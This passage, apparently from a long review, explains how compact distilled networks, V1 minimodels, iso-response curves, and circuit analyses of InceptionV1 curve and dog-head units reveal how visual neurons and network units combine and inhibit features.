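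The researchers chose some of those images between recording sessions. They trained the teacher on all the data recorded so far, searched 500,000 photographs for those on which its 25 networks disagreed most, and showed these to the monkey next. They also used "gaudy" images, made by pushing every colour value in a photograph to its minimum or maximum. For the same number of images, this selection gave better predictions of responses to ordinary photographs than random selection did.

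The small network, or student, has five convolutional layers of 100 filters and a readout that weights every position. That comes to about 136,000 weights, while one session supplied only about 2,000 images. When the researchers trained the student directly on the recordings, it overfitted and reached a median R² of just 0.11 after correction for noise. They therefore collected the teacher's responses to 12 million photographs and trained the student to minimize

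average over images of (student's response − teacher's response)²

The teacher's outputs contain no trial-to-trial noise, and their number is practically unlimited. They also reflect what the teacher learned from other sessions and from ResNet-50. But the student inherits the teacher's errors too.

To prune a student, the researchers passed 5,000 photographs through it and ranked the filters in each layer by how much their total activity varied between photographs. They removed as many of the least variable filters as they could while the rest still accounted for at least 90% of the variance in the layer's output. For example, if four filters contributed independently and accounted for 60%, 32%, 5% and 3% of the variance, they would remove the last two. They worked from the readout back to the first layer, then retrained the pruned student on the teacher's responses.

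The preprint's main text gives a different stopping rule, a 5% loss of accuracy relative to the teacher. The two rules may stop pruning at different points, because a filter with low variance can still matter if later layers amplify it. Retraining probably repairs much of the damage when pruning removes such a filter.

The result was one compact model for each of 219 neurons that the researchers had kept out of the teacher's main training:

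| Model | Convolutional filters | Median noise-corrected R² |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | About 150,000 | 0.60 |
| Compact model | 164 (median) | 0.55 |
| Linear readout from ResNet-50 | | 0.45 |

The filter count depends partly on the order in which layers are pruned. Pruning from the first layer to the last left a median of 264 filters instead of 164, so neither number is the minimum that a V4 neuron requires.

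Public accounts of the work give different figures. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *AI, monkey brains, and the virtue of small thinking* puts the compact model at about a thousandth of the original size, which is closer to the ratio of filters than of parameters. It also reports a lead of more than 30% over competing models, whereas the preprint reports about 50%. The two percentages may use different baselines, since 0.60 is about 33% higher than the best competitor's 0.45 and 50% higher than a typical competitor's 0.40.

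Accuracy scores from different papers are even harder to compare. An earlier V4 study reported 0.89 for a readout from a classifier. Cowley and colleagues traced about 0.15 of the gap between that score and their own to the formula for noise correction, and attributed the rest to stricter selection of neurons.

### Tests on real neurons

A compact model can be used to choose or create images that it predicts will strongly affect the neuron it models. The researchers made such images and showed them to two of the monkeys in later sessions.

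| Images | Compared with | Average change in V4 response |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 500,000 photographs | Random photographs | +137% |
| Synthesized to maximize the model's response | Random photographs | +153% |
| Photographs altered slightly to raise the response | The unaltered photographs | +84% |
| Photographs altered slightly to lower the response | The unaltered photographs | −33% |
| Preferred photographs with the most important patches blurred | The unblurred photographs | −46% |
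| Preferred photographs with random patches blurred | The unblurred photographs | −4% |

The slightly altered photographs are adversarial images, in which a small, calculated change to the pixels produces a large change in the model's output. The average change was at most about 4% of the intensity range. These images are a more demanding test than preferred photographs, because there are many ways to alter an image slightly and most should have very little effect.

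The electrodes may not have recorded the same cells in every session, so the researchers paired each neuron with the compact model that best predicted its responses to the other images shown that day. Some neurons probably got the model of a similar cell, but such mismatches would tend to weaken the effects in the table.

The models were much worse at predicting the size of the responses. They predicted that the synthesized images would evoke an average of 112 more spikes per second than the best photographs, but the real neurons responded about equally to both. R² was −26 for the synthesized images, far worse than predicting the average every time, and 0.2 for the preferred photographs, without noise correction. The preprint concludes that the models capture the neurons' preferences even well outside the training images. The results support this for the direction of the effect, but a reduced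 model should also predict its size, and these models do so reliably only near ordinary photographs.

### Shared filters and the consolidation step

The compact models have about 50 filters in each of the first three layers and five to ten in each later layer. From the second layer on, each filter processes one channel from the previous layer, and mixing weights then combine the results into new channels. The third layer's mixing weights thus reduce about 50 filtered maps to a handful. Cowley and colleagues call this the consolidation step.

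The researchers compared how the same layer responded to 10,000 photographs in models of different neurons. The responses were very similar in the first two layers and much less similar from the third onwards. The models' final outputs were only weakly correlated, with an average squared correlation of 0.11.

If the early filters are interchangeable, all the neurons should be able to share one set. The researchers tested this by training a single network to predict the responses of all 219 neurons from the same first three layers. With ten filters in each shared layer, the network outperformed the readout from ResNet-50, and its accuracy began to level off at about 50 filters per layer. Fixed random filters did worse, though the gap narrowed as more were added. V4 neurons can therefore respond to very different things without each needing its own early filters. If the same holds for units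 in one layer of an artificial network, a researcher could describe the early filters once, then describe each unit by how it combines them.

The number of filters also dropped after the third layer when the researchers pruned in the opposite order, so the drop was not an artefact of pruning order. However, every student started with the same five layers, and this architecture may have influenced where consolidation occurs. During training, the researchers also slightly blurred the weights in all layers but the first after every 500,000 images to make them easier to read, which affected how the filters looked.

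### How the dot detector works

Cowley and colleagues dissected one compact model whose preferred images were full of dots. Its early layers contained no dot-shaped filters (filters with an excitatory centre and an inhibitory surround), even though the model responded most to three or four small dots on the right of the image.

To find the filters responsible for its preference for small dots, the researchers showed it dots of different sizes, switched off one filter at a time and calculated

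effect of the filter = sum over sizes of (r′ − r)² / sum over sizes of r²

where r and r′ are the responses before and after, each measured from its own average over the sizes. If the model stops distinguishing sizes, r′ is 0 throughout and the effect is 1. If every response shifts by the same amount, the effect is 0, and if the differences between sizes shrink by half, it is 0.25.

One filter in the fourth layer had an effect of nearly 1, but no single filter in the third layer came close, so the preference had to come from several third-layer filters together. The researchers switched these off one by one, without restoring any, each time choosing the filter whose loss mattered least. They could remove about 40 of the 54 before the preference weakened much. Of the last 12, six performed a simple computation, and the others seemed redundant or weaker.

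The first two layers supply the six filters with maps of curved corners and edges. Four of the six are excitatory, and each picks up a different corner of the dot's outline. The other two are inhibitory and respond to large edges. The model adds the six outputs at every position and rectifies the sum:

output at a position = rect(c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + c₄ − e₁ − e₂ − θ)

Here the c are the corner signals, the e are the edge signals and θ is a threshold. The example below uses invented numbers and sets θ to 2.

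| Dot | Corner signals at one position | Total edge inhibition | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Small | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Large | 1, with the other three elsewhere | 2 | 0 |

A tiny dot excites the corner filters too weakly. A small dot produces four strong, overlapping corner signals and has little edge to cause inhibition. The corners of a large dot are too far apart for their signals to overlap, and its long edges suppress the response further. The fourth-layer filter then processes the result, and high activity in that filter marks a dot.

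The preference for several dots arises in a different way. Some fifth-layer filters spread excitation over a wide area around the dots, and others spread inhibition over a smaller one. After rectification, mainly the rim of the dotted region remains active. A single dot makes a region so small that its rim falls partly on inhibitory readout weights. Three dots make a rim that fits the excitatory part of the readout, and with many dots the rim lies outside it. (The preprint's main text instead credits the fourth-layer filter, whose large weights lie around its border.)

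Some real V4 neurons prefer dots. The researchers took five other compact models that looked like dot detectors and recorded from the neurons that best matched them. All five neurons had a preferred dot size, location and number, although these varied from cell to cell. The images synthesized for one of the neurons did not raise its response. The recordings confirm the neurons' preference for dots but do not show how it arises, so the corner-and-edge circuit remains a hypothesis about V4, even if it is correct for the compact model.

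The six-filter account explains responses to plain artificial dots. It could fall short on photographs, because the remaining third-layer filters may handle background texture or suppress other shapes.

### Two layers for V1

V1 is closer to the eye than V4, and its neurons can be approximated by even smaller models. Du and colleagues began with a four-layer convolutional network for mouse V1 and removed parts as long as the model stayed accurate. With one, two, three and four layers, the network accounted for 0.61, 0.71, 0.73 and 0.73 of the explainable variance.

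Du and colleagues repeated this for monkey V1, using the recordings from which Cadena's group had argued for at least four nonlinear steps. A two-layer model reached 0.56, and four layers did no better. They reported 0.50 for the best model from the earlier study. In the mouse, the new shallow models outperformed an earlier design mainly because their readout pools over a wide area instead of reading a single point. Some of the apparent need for depth may therefore have been a need for wider pooling.

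Next they reduced the number of filters. A network for all neurons together needed only 16 filters in its first layer, most of them striped or with a centre and a surround, but about 320 in its second. The large second layer turned out to serve the variety of neurons rather than any one of them. For each neuron, Du and colleagues kept the 16 first-layer filters fixed and trained a separate "minimodel" with up to 64 second-layer channels. They added a penalty on the readout weights w:

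penalty = (|w₁| + |w₂| + …)² / (w₁² + w₂² + …)

The penalty is 4 for four equal weights and 1 for a single weight, regardless of the weights' size. It therefore favors using fewer channels without shrinking the weights that remain. The models ended up with an average of 32 second-layer channels for mouse neurons and 7 for monkey neurons, while average accuracy stayed at 0.71 for mouse and 0.56 for monkey.

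This is pruning without a teacher. Direct training worked here but had failed for V4, probably because the researchers had roughly 30,000 or more training images per mouse and only 7,250 for the monkey recordings. The monkey minimodels, however, took their first layer from a network fitted to all the neurons. Extra images improved the fits considerably, but fitting more neurons together made almost no difference.

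Each minimodel is simple enough to write down in outline:

r = sum over channels c of w_c × (sum over positions p of W_p × rect(h_c at p))

where h_c is the drive of second-layer channel c, W weights the positions and w_c makes the channel excitatory or suppressive. This closely resembles the convolutional subunit model with more channels. The main difference is that the subunits read the processed outputs of 16 filters instead of the pixels.

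Du and colleagues used the minimodels to explain texture invariance, the tendency of a neuron to respond similarly to different samples of one texture. They showed four of the mice random crops from 16 photographs of textures. They first matched the textures' average spectra so that the textures could not be distinguished by coarse differences in detail. For each neuron, they measured how much of the variation in its responses depended on which texture the crop came from. The minimodels reproduced the differences between neurons in this measure.

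Texture invariance in the minimodels rose mainly at the readout rather than gradually from layer to layer. Two crops of a texture contain much the same elements in different places. A detector at one position will respond to one crop and not the other, but the sum of detector responses over a wide area changes less. As this explanation predicts, minimodels with wider pooling were more texture-invariant. Minimodels whose excitatory channels had less correlated activity were also more texture-invariant. Both findings are correlations across models, and narrowing the readout of a single minimodel would test the explanation more directly.

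Texture invariance also rose at the readout in the monkey minimodels, but the monkeys never saw these textures. Earlier recordings had suggested that monkey V1 is no more texture-invariant than a simple bank of filters, so the minimodel result needs to be tested in a separate experiment.

### From a compact network to a formula

The V4 compact models meet most of the definition of a reduced model. Each one predicts a single output, is thousands of times smaller than the teacher, and covers a definite set of inputs, namely still colour photographs shown for a tenth of a second. (The researchers are now extending the models to video, according to Pecchia, in *Small models, big insights into vision*.)

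How closely they match the teacher is less clear, because the scores of 0.60 and 0.55 compare each model with the neuron, not with the other model. In principle, two models with those scores could have a correlation of only 0.15. Training on the teacher's outputs makes such a low value very unlikely, but anyone who wants to explain the teacher should report directly how well the two models agree.

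The minimodels are reduced models in a looser sense. They simplify the architecture of an earlier network, but Du and colleagues fitted them to neurons rather than to that network's outputs. They are closer in form to the classical models, although their 16 shared filters of 25 by 25 pixels alone contain 10,000 weights.

About 150 filters fit on one page, which is a great improvement on 60 million parameters, but a reader still can't predict the model's response to a new image without running it. Even for the dot detector, the preprint ends with a diagram of the mechanism rather than a small equation that predicts responses to photographs.

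Some further simplification of the compact V4 models looks routine. Each readout map has 28 × 28 = 784 weights, so five to ten maps account for a third or more of a model's parameters. If a map is a smooth patch, a position, a width and a height could replace nearly all of its weights. Gabor functions with a few parameters each could replace early filters that resemble stripes, and near-duplicate filters could be merged.

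The nonlinearities are harder to simplify. The compact models can only rectify weighted sums, so any squaring, maximum or division must be spread over several filters. To find such an operation, a researcher must group filters that work together, plot the group's output against its inputs, and replace the group with a standard operation if the plot matches one. For the dot detector, the obvious candidate is a single rectified sum of four corner signals and two edge signals. After each replacement, the researcher should refit the remaining parameters and check how much accuracy the simpler model loses on photographs.

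It may be easier to include the standard operations in the student before distillation. Cowley and colleagues suggest adding divisive normalization, surround suppression or feedback, and expect this to be practical because the teacher can generate almost unlimited training data. The adjustable rectifier that Nguyen and colleagues fitted to cells in the cat could be added in the same way, with one fitted parameter per channel. If a student with normalization needs far fewer filters than one without it to reach the same accuracy, that is some evidence that the teacher's response involves division.

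### Applying the method to a classifier's units

Several projects have compressed image-classification networks to help explain the brain. Abbasi-Asl and Yu (2020), in *Interpretable modeling of neurons in cortical area V4*, used compressed convolutional networks because models with hundreds of filters gave no short description of a neuron. Kamali, Suratgar and colleagues (2025), in *Compression-enabled interpretability of voxelwise encoding models*, pruned AlexNet to predict brain scans of people watching films. They removed the least important filters one at a time until accuracy on the scans had fallen by 2%. The smaller networks predicted the scans about as well and gave a more stable picture of what each voxel, a small block of brain tissue, responds to most strongly. This study used AlexNet's features to model voxels and did not try to approximate AlexNet's own units.

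In the V4 study, the teacher's first stage is half of a ResNet-50, and the compact models replace both that stage and everything after it. So a network of about 12,000 parameters can replace some functions computed through the middle layers of a classifier, at least well enough to predict neurons' responses almost as accurately as the teacher does. The Nature version also reports strong compression for V1 and for the inferior temporal cortex, a later visual area.

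It is an open question whether units inside a classifier would compress as far. The procedure would be simpler, since the classifier can act as the teacher and no recordings or ensemble are needed. A researcher would run the classifier on millions of images, store one unit's pre-activation for each, then train and prune a student. This would avoid the shortage of data that made direct training fail for V4.

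The functions of many deep units might be harder to compress, though, because the V4 teacher learned its functions from a limited number of noisy recordings, which probably left them smoother. A polysemantic unit might need a separate set of late filters for each of its meanings. A sensible first experiment would use units in the early and middle layers and record how accuracy falls as the student shrinks. A sharp fall at a certain size would show roughly how much computation the unit needs, at least for students of that design.

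## Reading how a unit combines its features

A reduced model of a unit usually combines a few subunits using some rule of feature integration. Even without a reduced model, a researcher can learn a lot about the rule by showing the unit two features separately and then together.

Take two features, A and B, with strengths a and b that are 0 when the feature is absent and 1 when it is present. The first four rules below are the ones from the example of the two edge detectors, here with their formulas, and normalization joins them:

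| Rule | Formula | A alone | B alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | a + b | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Any-of | max(a, b) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All-of | rect(a + b − 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Suppression of A by B | rect(a − b) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pooled normalization | (a + b) / (1 + a + b) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

Many reduced models end in a step of the form rect(w₁a + w₂b − θ), where θ is a threshold. If each weight is larger than θ, either feature alone can produce a response. If neither weight exceeds θ but their sum does, the unit responds only when both features are present. A feature with a negative weight suppresses the response. The V4 dot detector, with its corner and edge signals, has this form. Suppression can also arrive late, as when a slow ON channel in the retinal network cuts short a fast OFF response.

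The all-of unit in the table responds to A alone once A's strength, a, exceeds 1, so it behaves like a logical "and" only if features in real images rarely get that strong. For the suppression rule, the pre-activations are 1, −1 and 0, which again show more than the output.

### Inputs that give the same response

Three responses don't always identify the rule. A unit that adds its features but saturates at 1, with response min(1, a + b), gives 1, 1 and 1, just as the maximum does. Every formula in the table except the maximum depends only on a weighted sum, either a + b or a − b. The sum, all-of and normalization rows all use a + b and differ only in the function they then apply to it.

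In the classic test, an experimenter presents two stimuli separately and then together. De and colleagues (2022) object in *Coding of chromatic spatial contrast by macaque V1 neurons* that a neuron may fail this test because of a firing threshold or saturation, even if it adds its inputs perfectly.

The solution is to look for different mixtures of A and B that produce the same response. *The iso-response method* (Gollisch and Herz, 2012) reviews experiments of this kind. If the response is g(a + b) and g is rising, two mixtures give the same response only if they have the same a + b, whatever the shape of g. Plotting mixtures that give the same response, with a on one axis and b on the other, produces an iso-response curve whose shape depends on how the features combine. The table below lists how much A is needed to keep the combined signal at 1 for three amounts of B.

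| Combined signal | b = 0 | b = 0.6 | b = 0.8 | Shape of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | Straight, falling |
| a² + b² | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | Round (a quarter circle) |
| max(a, b) | 1 | 1 | 1 | Square corner |
| a × b | No amount is enough | 1.67 | 1.25 | Never reaches the axes |
| a − b | 1 | 1.6 | 1.8 | Straight, rising |

For the maximum, B makes no difference until b reaches 1, and then A makes no difference. Multiplication is the strict version of "both", since no amount of A can make up for the absence of B. (Gated units in language models have a multiplication built in.)

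One curve can't separate subtraction from division. Both a − b and a/(1 + b) equal 1 when b is 0, 0.6 and 0.8 and a is 1, 1.6 and 1.8, respectively. At a response of 2, however, when b is 0.6, a must be 2.6 for subtraction and 3.2 for division. The lines for subtraction are parallel, while those for division get steeper at higher responses, so it is worth tracing curves for at least two response levels.

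Gollisch and Herz used the method to determine which of three quantities hearing cells in locusts use to measure the strength of a sound: the summed amplitude of the tones, their energy (the sum of squares), or the average absolute pressure. They played two tones together and adjusted the amplitudes until a cell fired at a fixed rate, such as 175 spikes per second. The amplitude pairs that produced this rate lay on an ellipse, as the energy hypothesis predicts for a cell that is more sensitive to one tone than the other. Curves for other firing rates were scaled copies of the same ellipse.

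With pairs of very short clicks, the curve was nearly straight when the clicks came close together and nearly a circle when they were further apart. The eardrum adds pressures that arrive almost at once, the cell then squares the result, and its membrane adds up the squares over a longer time. So a cell can follow two rules at two stages, and the spacing of the inputs determines which one an experimenter sees.

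In the salamander retina, experimenters varied the contrast in each half of a ganglion cell's receptive field and traced the curve of contrast pairs that gave equal responses. For most OFF cells, the curve was round where both halves got darker. Where one half got brighter instead, the curve ran nearly parallel to an axis, so the brightening barely affected the response. This shape is characteristic of subunits that rectify and then square. In a minority of cells, the curve for spike count had a notch where both halves darkened equally, so these cells needed unusually little contrast when the stimulus was uniform. The curve for the timing of the first spike had no notch.

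De and colleagues applied the method to 98 neurons in monkey V1, using coloured edges. A straight line predicted the results nearly as well as a curve for the simple cells and the cells that compare colours across space, but a curve tended to be better for the other 47 neurons.

This takes seconds for a network unit, because the researcher can keep halving the search interval until the response reaches the target. With more than two features, the researcher can minimize the difference between the response and a target value from many starting points, which is how *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience* sets up the problem.

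The axes should be features of the image or of a layer at least two steps back, because the outputs of the layer just before the unit always give a straight curve. If rectification is the network's only nonlinearity and the researcher blends two patterns in varying amounts, the curve is made of straight pieces, so a squaring unit will produce a polygon that looks roughly round.

### Curve detectors

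The best-studied rule for combining features in a trained image network belongs to a family of ten units in InceptionV1, an older image classifier. Each unit responds to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels at its own preferred orientation. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) concentrates on one of them, channel 379 of layer mixed3b.

When images were sorted by the unit's pre-activation, strong positive values came from curves at the preferred orientation, and weak positive values came from curves that were too flat or slightly rotated. Values near zero came mostly from straight lines and images without arcs. The most negative values came from curves more than 45° away from the preferred orientation. The unit was active in only 11% of cases, so its output doesn't show most of this range.

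One of their experiments works much like the response table. They rotated angles made of two straight lines. The unit responded somewhat when either line matched the direction of its preferred curve, and most when both did. It therefore doesn't require all parts of the curve, and the parts reinforce one another. The response grew further as they rounded the angles into arcs.

The weights give the same account. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, looked at how the unit reads the simpler curve detectors in the layer before. For an early detector with a similar orientation, the positive weights themselves form a curve, so the unit checks for a matching piece of curve at each point along the arc. Early detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights at the same points. In outline, the rule is

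r = rect(sum along the arc of (matching pieces − opposing pieces) − θ)

The rule adds the matching pieces, then subtracts the opposing pieces (suppression) and a threshold θ. As an invented example, suppose an arc has five points, each matching or opposing piece counts 1, and θ is 2. A full curve gives 5 − 2 = 3. Two matching pieces alone give 2 − 2 = 0, and a full curve with three opposing pieces gives 5 − 3 − 2 = 0.

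This outline omits a narrow intermediate stage that also rectifies the signal between the two layers. Olah and colleagues ignored the rectification and multiplied the two sets of weights together. The result is easier to read, but they acknowledge that it is an approximation.

There are also reasons to doubt that "curve detector" covers everything the unit does. One of the researchers labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing the unit's responses. Images labelled as curves or imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's average output. Cammarata and colleagues think much of the rest comes from labelling errors and noisy images, and when they looked more closely, they found faint curves that the labeller had missed in many images. They also found that barely visible changes in a drawn curve could shift the response by several standard deviations, an effect that a smooth formula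 in angle and radius would miss.

In *Curve Circuits* (2021), the same group tested their understanding by setting the weights of a small replacement network by hand. Its artificial curve units responded to drawn curves much as the real ones did, over a range of radii and orientations. In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah notes that the author who chose the weights did so without looking at the original network. This makes the test strong, because the author could not have copied details without understanding them. Shah also notes that the replacement was not robust to colour and texture, as the original was. It reproduces the rule for shape without the parts of the circuit that make the rule work on photographs.

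The replacement has about 50,000 parameters, several times as many as a compact V4 model, but it can be described briefly. Simple stripe filters combine into lines, then small curves, then larger ones. At each step, a unit has positive weights along the shape it detects. Most units are rotated copies of others, which Shah estimates reduces the amount to explain by a factor of about 50. Parameter count is therefore a poor measure of how hard a reduced model is to understand.

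Later work changed the list of features but not the rule. The ten units leave gaps between their preferred orientations. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the network and found features that match the known units and others that fill several of the gaps. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) treats both the units and the autoencoder features as slices of one continuous quantity, the orientation of the curve. One method, which allows a feature to have several dimensions, recovered all orientations as a single block.

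Suppose a later unit responds to a curve at any orientation. We can describe it as applying an any-of rule to the ten units, or as using the single block to measure how strongly a curve is present, regardless of its angle. Both descriptions can predict the same responses, so a rule read from a reduced model only has a meaning together with the features it combines.

### Joining two cases in a dog-head unit

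Deeper in InceptionV1, some units respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces. Olah and colleagues found that the network does this with two mirrored pathways over three layers, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, rather than by detecting any jumble of fur, eyes and snout. Units in each pathway inhibit those in the other, and a final set of units responds to either pathway. The researchers call this "unioning over cases".

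The arrangement is also sensitive to position. Units that detect a head with a neck respond only when the head is on the correct side. In the final step, the excitatory regions for the two cases extend in different directions from the centre, so the snout ends up at the same point for both.

The final rule depends on how strong the inhibition is. Let a and b be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head, and let k be the strength of the inhibition:

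left = rect(a − kb)

right = rect(b − ka)

head = left + right

Either case alone gives a response of 1. When both are fully present, the response is 2(1 − k). Without inhibition (k = 0), this equals 2, and the unit follows the sum rule. With k = 0.5 it equals 1, as under the any-of rule. With k = 1 it equals 0, so the unit responds to either case alone but not to both together. Olah and colleagues remark that the circuit shows some of this exclusive-or (XOR) behavior.

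The rules also differ at intermediate strengths. With k = 0.5, a clear left-facing head (a = 1) and weak evidence for the other direction (b = 0.5) give 0.75, whereas a true maximum would give 1. Photographs will rarely show which rule the unit follows, since two opposite heads seldom occupy the same spot, so a researcher would have to blend the two cases at several strengths. Olah and colleagues read the circuit mainly from its weights and left the test of editing those weights for later. They also mention more direct connections that bypass the two pathways, which could change the response to a blend.

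The form of an any-of rule doesn't show whether its cases are related. Another InceptionV1 unit responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and its formula could look just like the dog-head unit's. We have to check what each branch responds to in order to see that the dog-head unit detects one thing from two sides, while the other unit mixes unrelated things.

### What inhibition is for

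Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2024) write in *Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds* that about half the weights in a typical deep network are negative. They argue that explanations such as "a rabbit detector combines ears, legs and eyes" are incomplete because they leave these weights out.

Looking at the images that inhibit a unit most is a useful way to study inhibition in the first layer of InceptionV1, where those images are roughly the unit's preferred ones with the colours reversed. In deeper layers, the two sets look unrelated. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) confirmed this in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* by showing volunteers the most exciting images for a feature. The volunteers could then pick out the most inhibiting image for first-layer features but not for later ones.

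Rectification sets negative pre-activations to zero, so pushing one further below zero doesn't change the unit's output. A negative weight therefore matters only when there is excitation to cancel. For example, a banana detector might respond to the yellow curve of a duck's bill unless other features of the duck inhibit it. Hamblin and colleagues therefore look for images that strongly excite and strongly inhibit a unit at the same time, which they call maximally tense images.

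To find them, they split the response into contributions from an earlier layer. With hᵢ as the output of earlier unit i and f as the pre-activation of the unit under study, the contribution is the same product as in the ActGrad pruning score, but with its sign kept:

Sᵢ = hᵢ × ∂f/∂hᵢ

The positive contributions add up to the excitation E⁺, and the sizes of the negative ones add up to the inhibition E⁻. The split makes sense only if E⁺ − E⁻ follows the actual response. The researchers tested this for 20 randomly chosen category scores in several classifiers, using all the images in a standard validation set. The correlation was close to its maximum for contributions from most layers but much lower for contributions from the pixels. Batch normalization layers also disrupted it.

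A high correlation is a weaker result than exact additivity. In a network whose only nonlinearities are rectification and max operations, the summed contributions differ from the response by an offset that depends on the biases and on which units are on. The test shows that this offset varies little from image to image compared with the response. For the layer directly before the unit, additivity holds almost by construction.

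Hamblin and colleagues then returned to the curve detector, channel 379, and plotted E⁺ against E⁻ for each image:

| Excitation | Inhibition | What the images contain |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Curves at the preferred orientation |
| Low | High | Curves at the opposing orientation |
| Near zero | Near zero | Patches of uniform colour |
| High | High | Both kinds of evidence |

The last two rows show why the split is useful. A plain patch and a tense image can both have a pre-activation near zero, but the plain patch contains nothing the unit responds to, while the tense image contains a curve that would have activated the unit if nothing had opposed it.

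Some tense images are easy to understand because a preferred curve lies in one part of the image and an opposing curve in another. In others, the excitation and inhibition come from different channels that read the same patch, so a heat map doesn't help. For each of these images, the researchers synthesized two new ones, one to reproduce the excitatory contributions and one to reproduce the inhibitory contributions.

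They also arranged 10,000 images on a map by their contributions, so that images which affect the unit for similar reasons lie close together. For another unit in the same layer, the most inhibiting images suggest that coarse patterns suppress it. On the map, this inhibition is useful where coarse and preferred patterns meet, because it keeps the response moderate there.

The same check is simple with a reduced model. The researcher sets the negative weights to zero and lists the images that now produce a response. Inhibition normally prevents these mistaken responses. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez report "virtual lesioning" experiments of this general kind in support of their account.

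### Inhibition that only cancels interference

Simultaneous excitation and inhibition can also occur when an image contains nothing relevant to the unit. The cause is superposition. Suppose a layer has two units but stores three features, and a later unit should respond only to A:

| Features present | h₁ | h₂ | Later unit, rect(h₁ − h₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
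| A and B | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Feature C excites the later unit by 1 and inhibits it by 1. An image of C is therefore tense, although C is unrelated to A. The negative weight is there only to remove the false signal that arises because C shares h₁ with A.

In the example, the later unit gives 1, 0 and 0 for A alone, B alone and both, which matches the response table's row for suppression of A by B. B does silence the unit, but this is a by-product of cancelling C, and it does the network little harm as long as A and B rarely occur together. Olah and colleagues describe a natural case of such sharing in InceptionV1. The network has a clean car detector that responds to windows above wheels, and the next layer spreads its signal over units that mainly detect dogs. Later layers can still recover "dog" if cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place.

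Hamblin and colleagues demonstrated the problem in small networks trained to compute the absolute value of each of six inputs. Since |x| = rect(x) + rect(−x), an exact solution needs 12 hidden units. In networks with 12, each input affected only its own output. In networks with 10, 8 or 6, each input also excited and inhibited other outputs, but the two effects cancelled well enough for the network to work.

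They compared this with a task that needs inhibition however many units there are. The network received six pairs of inputs and had to report whether exactly one of each pair was on. One solution for a pair is

rect(a + b) − 2 × rect(a + b − 1)

When both inputs are on, the first term adds 2 and the second subtracts 2. This inhibition serves the computation, and it appeared in the network that had enough hidden units. In the smaller networks, interference produced the same pattern between unrelated pairs, and the contributions alone did not distinguish useful inhibition from interference.

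In a full-size classifier nobody knows the right answer in advance, so the researchers looked for an indirect sign. Interference from a shared feature should disturb many units at once. They took 20 units per layer of InceptionV1, selected a set of images for each, and calculated

uniqueness = number of different images / (number of units × images per unit)

With ten images per unit, the value is 1 if all 200 images are different and 0.05 if every unit has the same ten. It stayed near 1 in every layer for the most exciting images, but fell substantially in the deeper layers for the images with the largest total contributions, as superposition predicts. The drop is suggestive but not conclusive, since it could also occur because some photographs are busier than others and contain features that affect every unit.

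*Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* reports that pruned circuits for single categories often did better than the full network on a measure of how well they replace it. The median score peaked at 188% of the unpruned baseline, with 13.3% of connections left. The proposed explanation is that the full network uses inhibition to settle conflicts between interfering pathways, and a small circuit no longer contains those pathways.

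A practical way to check a reduced model is to run each tense image through other units in the same layer. If the image is tense for most of them, the negative subunit is probably cancelling interference, so there is little reason to name it. Hamblin and colleagues conclude that a clean account of inhibition in deep layers will require better ways of separating features. Inhibition should be easier to interpret in early layers, because they detect edges, which are common in images, and theory predicts less superposition for common features.

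### Neurons with a preferred and a suppressive feature

Evidence from visual cortex suggests that specific suppression is widespread. The most detailed evidence is in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, published in final form in November 2026. The researchers recorded 453 neurons in V1 and 394 in V4, using two monkeys for each area, while the animals looked at natural images. They trained digital twins of the neurons and kept those neurons for which the twin's predictions correlated above 0.4 with the average responses to new images. This left 443 neurons in V1 but only 205 in V4.

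The twins then predicted each neuron's response to 1.2 million photographs. Some neurons were nearly silent except for a few images. Others fired even during a blank grey screen, and their responses to photographs went both above and below this baseline. The researchers separated the groups by the skewness of the predicted responses, which is high when a few large values stand out. They set the cutoff at 2.0, the skewness of an exponential distribution, but the neurons form a continuum and the exact cutoff doesn't affect the main findings. In V1, 315 neurons fell below the cutoff and were classed as non-sparse, as were 168 in V4.

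The baseline makes suppression visible. A unit that computes rect(a − b) gives 0 for both B alone and a blank image. With a baseline of 1, it computes rect(1 + a − b), which gives 1 for a blank image, 2 for A, 0 for B and 1 for both. The curve detector in InceptionV1 resembles a neuron with no baseline activity, so a researcher has to look at its pre-activation to see suppression.

For each non-sparse neuron, the ten images that activated it least were about as similar to one another as the ten that activated it most, as measured by a model of human perception. In V1, the least activating images differed from the preferred ones in orientation, stripe width, texture or several of these. By contrast, the least activating images for a simulated classical simple cell were the preferred pattern with its stripes shifted, and those for a simulated complex cell had nothing in common.

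The study also tested a rule for how the two features combine. The researchers measured how similar each of about 200,000 images was to a V4 neuron's most and least activating images, and fitted

response ≈ c₀ + c₁ × (similarity to the most activating) + c₂ × (similarity to the least activating)

In many non-sparse neurons, the response rose with the first similarity and fell with the second. The formula explained 23% of the variance in the twins' responses on average, compared with 4% when random images replaced both reference images. Replacing either one alone also made the fit worse. For sparse neurons, the formula explained 13%, and the least activating image added almost nothing. The second feature therefore matters for non-sparse neurons, but a weighted difference of two similarities is still a very incomplete reduced model, leaving more than three quarters of the variance unexplained.

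Most of these results describe the twins, so the researchers also checked the real neurons. They looked up each neuron's recorded response to the test image its twin ranked lowest. In non-sparse neurons, this response was typically below baseline. Twins with different starting points or designs also agreed on which images were extreme. The same pattern appeared in three visual areas of the mouse.

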